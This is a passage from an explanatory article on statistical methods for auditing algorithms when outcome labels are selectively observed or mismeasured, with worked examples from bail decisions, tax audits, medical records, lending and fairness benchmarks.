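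Courts see misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, only among the defendants they release. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge's defendants resemble everyone else's, so the misconduct rate for a judge who released everyone would be a good estimate for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, but researchers can estimate this rate by extending the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges. Suppose judges who release 60%, 70% and 80% of defendants see misconduct among 24%, 27% and 30% of the people they release. A straight line through these figures gives 36% for a judge who releases everyone.

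Arnold and colleagues made this calculation for each race. They used the same method to estimate how many defendants would commit misconduct but receive a release recommendation from the algorithm. The third row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and have a recommendation for release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
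| Share with a recommendation for release, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |

The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This figure is an average over defendants who would commit misconduct and those who would not. Among those who would not, the difference was not statistically significant.

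A calculation based only on released defendants gave a figure 1.2 points lower. Selection therefore made little difference to this measure, but establishing that required correcting for it. In their later study of the same courts, Arnold and colleagues found that correcting a conventional model for selection reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the measured discrimination. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) also applied the method to the judges, and attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions and the rest to differences in risk.

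The method needs three assumptions. First, courts must assign cases nearly at random. Recorded characteristics of defendants and cases were balanced across judges, which partly supports this assumption. Second, judges must affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. This would fail if, for example, lenient judges also gave sterner warnings about missing hearings. Third, the trend must continue beyond the most lenient judges. Some New York judges release at least 85% of defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend very far. In the numerical example, the most lenient judge detains 20% of defendants. The true overall misconduct rate is 24% if none of those detained would commit misconduct, and 44% if all of them would.

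Differences in leniency also cannot be used to detect errors in the label. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the estimate of 43.6% is too high, and data from a judge who released everyone would give the same inflated figure.

### Better measurements and negative controls

To find errors in a label, an auditor needs a better measurement of the outcome, but only for a sample of people. In the earlier example of two districts, 20% of people in each were ill, but doctors recorded 90% of cases in one district and 60% in the other. Suppose researchers thoroughly examine 500 random people in each district. They can expect to find about 100 ill people in each, and the old records should list about 90 of them in the first district and 60 in the second. Dividing the recorded illness rates of 18% and 12% by these detection rates of 90% and 60% gives 20% for both districts.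 This assumes that the examination is accurate and that the people who agree to it resemble the rest of their district. The blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used served a similar purpose, although hospitals usually have such results only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

A subsample can also help to correct other columns. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and addresses. They then calculated the racial gap in audits in two ways:

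- They compared averages, weighting each taxpayer by this probability. This understates the gap if the IRS audits Black people more than others with the same estimated probability.
- They fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more.

The researchers tested these conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. This conclusion holds for the whole country only if taxpayers elsewhere follow the same patterns. Records from six other states gave similar results.

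A negative control is an association that should be zero if there is no bias. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites research on COVID-19 vaccines that used negative controls to decide which differences between people to adjust for. A vaccine takes time to work, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people should be equally likely to catch the disease in the first few days after a dose. If the vaccinated people catch it less often in those days, they probably differ in some other way, such as being more cautious, and the researchers need to adjust for more characteristics.

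The method can detect selection as well as confounding. An epidemiologist who already knew that diseases A and B were unrelated in the imaginary town could have used them as a negative control. The strong link between them in the hospital's 190 records would have been a reason to distrust other patterns there. But a negative control can miss a bias. Cautious people may avoid infections but break their legs as often as anyone else, so finding no link between vaccination and broken legs would not rule out a difference in caution between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

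### Comparing records with a trial

Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure the bias in hospital records about a treatment. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, they compare the average outcome of treated patients in the trial with that of treated patients in the records. The difference is the size of the bias for those patients, but it does not identify the cause. Demirel and colleagues developed a method for distinguishing several causes by where the bias is largest.

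Suppose half the patients of a certain type are frail, but nobody records which ones. With treatment, 40% of the frail patients and 80% of the others recover, so the recovery rate in a trial is 60%. In ordinary practice, doctors treat 30% of the frail patients and 90% of the others, so 70% of the treated patients in the records recover. A model trained on those records would overestimate the recovery rate with treatment for this type of patient by 10 percentage points.

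For a second type of patient, frailty has the same effect on recovery, but doctors treat 90% of both frail and sturdy patients, so the records give the correct rate of 60%. Treatment is also easier to predict for these patients, because doctors treat 90% of them but only 60% of the first type. Confounding tends to be worst where the recorded characteristics predict treatment poorly, and other biases leave different signs.

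| Cause of the bias | Hard to predict where the bias is large |
|---|---|
| A hidden factor affects treatment and outcome | Treatment and outcome |
| A hidden factor affects entry into the records and outcome | Entry and outcome |
| A hidden factor affects outcome and is more common in one population than the other | Outcome |

Demirel and colleagues separately treat the case where both the treatment and the outcome affect who enters the records. Their example is the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study. In its observational data, hormone therapy after menopause appeared to protect women against heart disease and stroke, but in the study's own trial it increased the risk. The observational data over-represented women who had started the therapy before enrolling and continued without early problems.

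The method needs individual records from both a sound trial and an observational study of similar patients. The mathematical results assume a single hidden yes-or-no factor that is unrelated to the recorded characteristics, although simulations with a continuous hidden factor gave similar results. The method also assumes that treatment decisions would be fairly predictable if one knew everything relevant about the patient. If doctors followed different habits, treatment could be hard to predict even with no confounding.

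### Records from several settings

Many organisations have no trial to compare with but do have records from several hospitals, branches or years. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) shows how changes between such settings can help distinguish a hidden selection rule from a hidden common cause.

They begin with a linear example in which a recorded variable, W, affects another, X. In one version, a hidden variable Z also affects X:

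X = αZ + γW + noise

If the average of Z rises from 0 in one setting to δ in another, the average of X among cases with W = w rises from γw to γw + αδ. The distribution of W does not change, because Z has no effect on it.

In the other version there is no Z, but a case enters the records only if a hidden score, S, is above a cut-off, τ:

X = γW + noise

S = aX + noise, recorded if S > τ

Changing the cut-off changes the distribution of X among recorded cases with a given W. It also changes the distribution of W among recorded cases, because W affects X and so affects a case's chance of being recorded.

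For example, W could be how long pupils study and X their exam marks. The table compares three schools with 1,000 pupils each. The second school has better teachers than the first, but nobody records this difference. The third has the same teachers as the first but discards half of its low marks.

| School | Recorded pupils who study long hours | High marks among those pupils | High marks among the others |
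|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Better teachers | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Half of low marks discarded | 56% | 89% | 57% |

The third school's recorded pupils seem to study more, which is a sign of selection. Someone who looked only at the marks might conclude that the school also had better teachers.

In general, when a hidden selection rule changes, all its recorded causes appear to shift, including indirect ones such as study hours. When a hidden common cause changes, only its direct effects appear to shift. Nanavati and colleagues wrote a program that looks for these patterns in four steps:

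1. For each variable, test whether its distribution, given its direct recorded causes, differs between each pair of settings.
2. Find groups of variables that tend to shift between the same settings.
3. Divide the number of variables in each group by the number in the group plus all their recorded direct and indirect causes.
4. If the result is at least 0.6, classify the group as affected by selection. Otherwise, classify it as affected by a hidden common cause.

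The program needs a causal graph of the recorded variables, which researchers can supply or estimate from the data. The theory also assumes that real changes are sparse and independent, meaning that each variable's mechanism stays the same between most pairs of settings and that a change in one mechanism does not make a change in another more likely. This is plausible in a laboratory where scientists alter one thing at a time, but less plausible in a hospital where a new manager changes admissions, staffing and record-keeping in the same month. Those changes would coincide even without a hidden variable.

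A hidden common cause could also happen to affect a set of variables and all their recorded causes, which would look exactly like selection. In that case the program infers selection, because it usually needs fewer arrows. As with the two towns, this inference depends on a judgement about which process is more plausible.

In tests on simulated data with 3 to 13 variables, the program classified the biases perfectly when the researchers specified which variables had shifted. When it had to detect the shifts itself, it made some mistakes but clearly outperformed the five rival methods. It worked about as well with an estimated causal graph as with the true one. The simulated selection was strong, keeping only the top 15% of cases.

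The researchers also used measurements of eleven molecules in human immune cells under different laboratory interventions. They created a hidden common cause by removing the measurements of one molecule, the protein PKC. They created selection bias by keeping only the 20% of cells with the most PKC and then removing its measurements. The program classified both biases correctly. In the selection case, it identified six of PKC's eight direct and indirect causes, but also some molecules that were not causes according to the standard graph.

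These tests support the theory, but the researchers created the biases and made them strong. The method also can't detect a selection rule that never changes, such as an admission rule shared by every hospital in the comparison. Even when its result is correct, the method identifies the kind of bias and the variables affected, but not the true rate in the population where the model will be used.

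### Bounds on what nobody recorded

An auditor with no further evidence can still work out which values are possible. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 600 get them, and 60 of those borrowers default. If none of the other 400 applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 6%. If all of them would have, it is 46%. The auditor can narrow this range only by making assumptions.

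Suppose 20 of the 400 borrowers with steady jobs defaulted, as did 40 of the 200 without steady jobs. Of the rejected applicants, 100 had steady jobs and 300 did not.

| Assumption about the rejected applicants | Default rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| They would default at least as often as borrowers | 10% to 46% |
| They would default one to three times as often as borrowers | 10% to 18% |
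| They would default as often as borrowers with the same job status | 12.5% |

The last row assumes that repayment is missing at random among people with the same recorded features. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that this kind of assumption also determines single values for a model's accuracy and fairness, provided every kind of applicant has some chance of a recorded outcome. The assumption can fail if decisions depended on unrecorded interviews, as in the earlier lending example.

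Liu and colleagues also prove that one can sometimes choose between two models without this assumption. Suppose a bank's current model and a new one disagree about 200 applicants in each of two groups. In each group, the bank lent to 150 of them, and their records show that the new model was right about 110 and the current one about 40. Even if the current model were right about all 50 others, it would be right about only 90 in total. The new model therefore makes at least 20 fewer errors in each group, although nobody knows either model's true error rate.

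The general method also assumes that every missing outcome agrees with the current model's decision, which is the assumption least favorable to a rival model. If a rival still makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap between the groups' approval rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues show how to construct the rival with the largest guaranteed improvement. This could matter in court, because American employment law can prohibit a hiring practice if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests.

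The result assumes a fairness measure that compares only approval rates, which don't depend on the missing outcomes. The method also requires records with both good and bad outcomes for every kind of applicant, so it can't be applied where a lender rejected everyone below a strict cut-off.

### How much bias a fairness measure can withstand

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculate similar ranges for measures of fairness. Their method needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. It has three steps:

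1. Draw a causal graph that includes the suspected bias, such as an arrow from a person's group to errors in their label.
2. Choose a limit on the amount of bias, such as 2% of labels being wrong, and add any other assumptions.
3. Have a computer search all the causal models that fit the data, the graph and the limit, and report the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure.

A few wrong labels can hide a gap between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of them labeled positive, and a model identifies 160 of those 200 in each group. Its true positive rate is 80% in both, so it appears fair. But suppose up to 20 labels in each group are wrong. If 20 people in one group whom both the labels and the model class as negative are really positive, the actual rate there is 160 of 220, or 73%. If 20 of the positives that the model seems to miss in the other group are really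 negative, the actual rate there is 160 of 180, or 89%. With only 2% of labels wrong, the real gap could therefore be as large as 16 points.

Fawkes and colleagues looked for three kinds of bias in 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. Two were proxy labels and selection, and the third arises when another policy of the same organisation, such as a bank's interest rates, changes the outcome. Every dataset had at least one of the three, and about 60% had all of them. Fawkes and colleagues based these figures on their judgements about how each dataset arose.

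They then trained models to satisfy various fairness measures on these datasets and calculated how far each measure could be from its recorded value. The measures differed considerably:

- Demographic parity, which requires the model to select the same share of each group, was the most robust.
- Measures that compare true positive or false positive rates were more fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than either comparison alone, because it depends on the worse of the two.
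- Predictive parity, which requires people selected by the model to have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group, was the most fragile.

Researchers in one experiment trained a model on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds. They then calculated how unfair the model could be if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing from the data. The worst case was the maximum value of the unfairness measure, so the original test gave almost no evidence that the model was fair.

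Demographic parity is robust to wrong labels because it does not use labels, but that is not a good enough reason to prefer it. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving the same share of each group, even if it chose the best applicants from one group and picked at random from the other.

### Whether the bounds are useful

One objection to this approach is that the ranges are often too wide to guide a decision. An earlier method for bounding racial gaps without further assumptions could not even establish whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less than others. Elzayn and colleagues obtained a much narrower range by adding two assumptions and testing them on the North Carolina records. The first range was wide because data on names, addresses and audits do not settle the question by themselves, and reporting a single figure from them would have hidden that uncertainty.

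A wide range may also be enough for a particular decision. A bank that needs to know only whether fewer than half of its applicants would default can tell from the range of 6% to 46%. Liu and colleagues' comparison of models is similarly useful, because a regulator can identify the better model without knowing how good either one is.

A harder objection to answer is that the assumptions behind a narrower range can be as untestable as the ones they replace. For example, an auditor can't use repayment records to test the assumption that rejected applicants would default at most three times as often as borrowers. A causal graph can also be wrong, and an auditor who wants a reassuring result can assume very little bias.

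Fawkes and colleagues give an example from Compas, the dataset about reoffending. They assume that everyone recorded as reoffending did so, but that some reoffenders escaped detection. If they also assume that the chance of detection does not depend on a person's characteristics, the recorded reoffenders are a random sample of all reoffenders. The share of reoffenders that the model fails to identify can then be estimated as a single figure instead of a range. But if detection depends on how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood, that figure may be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and advise starting with few assumptions and then adding others to see which ones affect the result.

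Bounds can also show how strong an assumption needs to be. Suppose the bank makes a profit if fewer than 15% of all 1,000 applicants default. Since 60 borrowers defaulted, that means fewer than 90 defaults among the 400 people it rejected, or a rate below 22.5%. Analysts who disagree about the rejected applicants can then debate whether that group's default rate would be below 22.5%.

They could also test it by having the bank lend to 50 of the rejected applicants, chosen at random. If 15 default, the estimated default rate for all 1,000 applicants is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 23%. The 50 loans would narrow the range from 40 points to about 10, but the bank would bear the losses on the 15 defaults.
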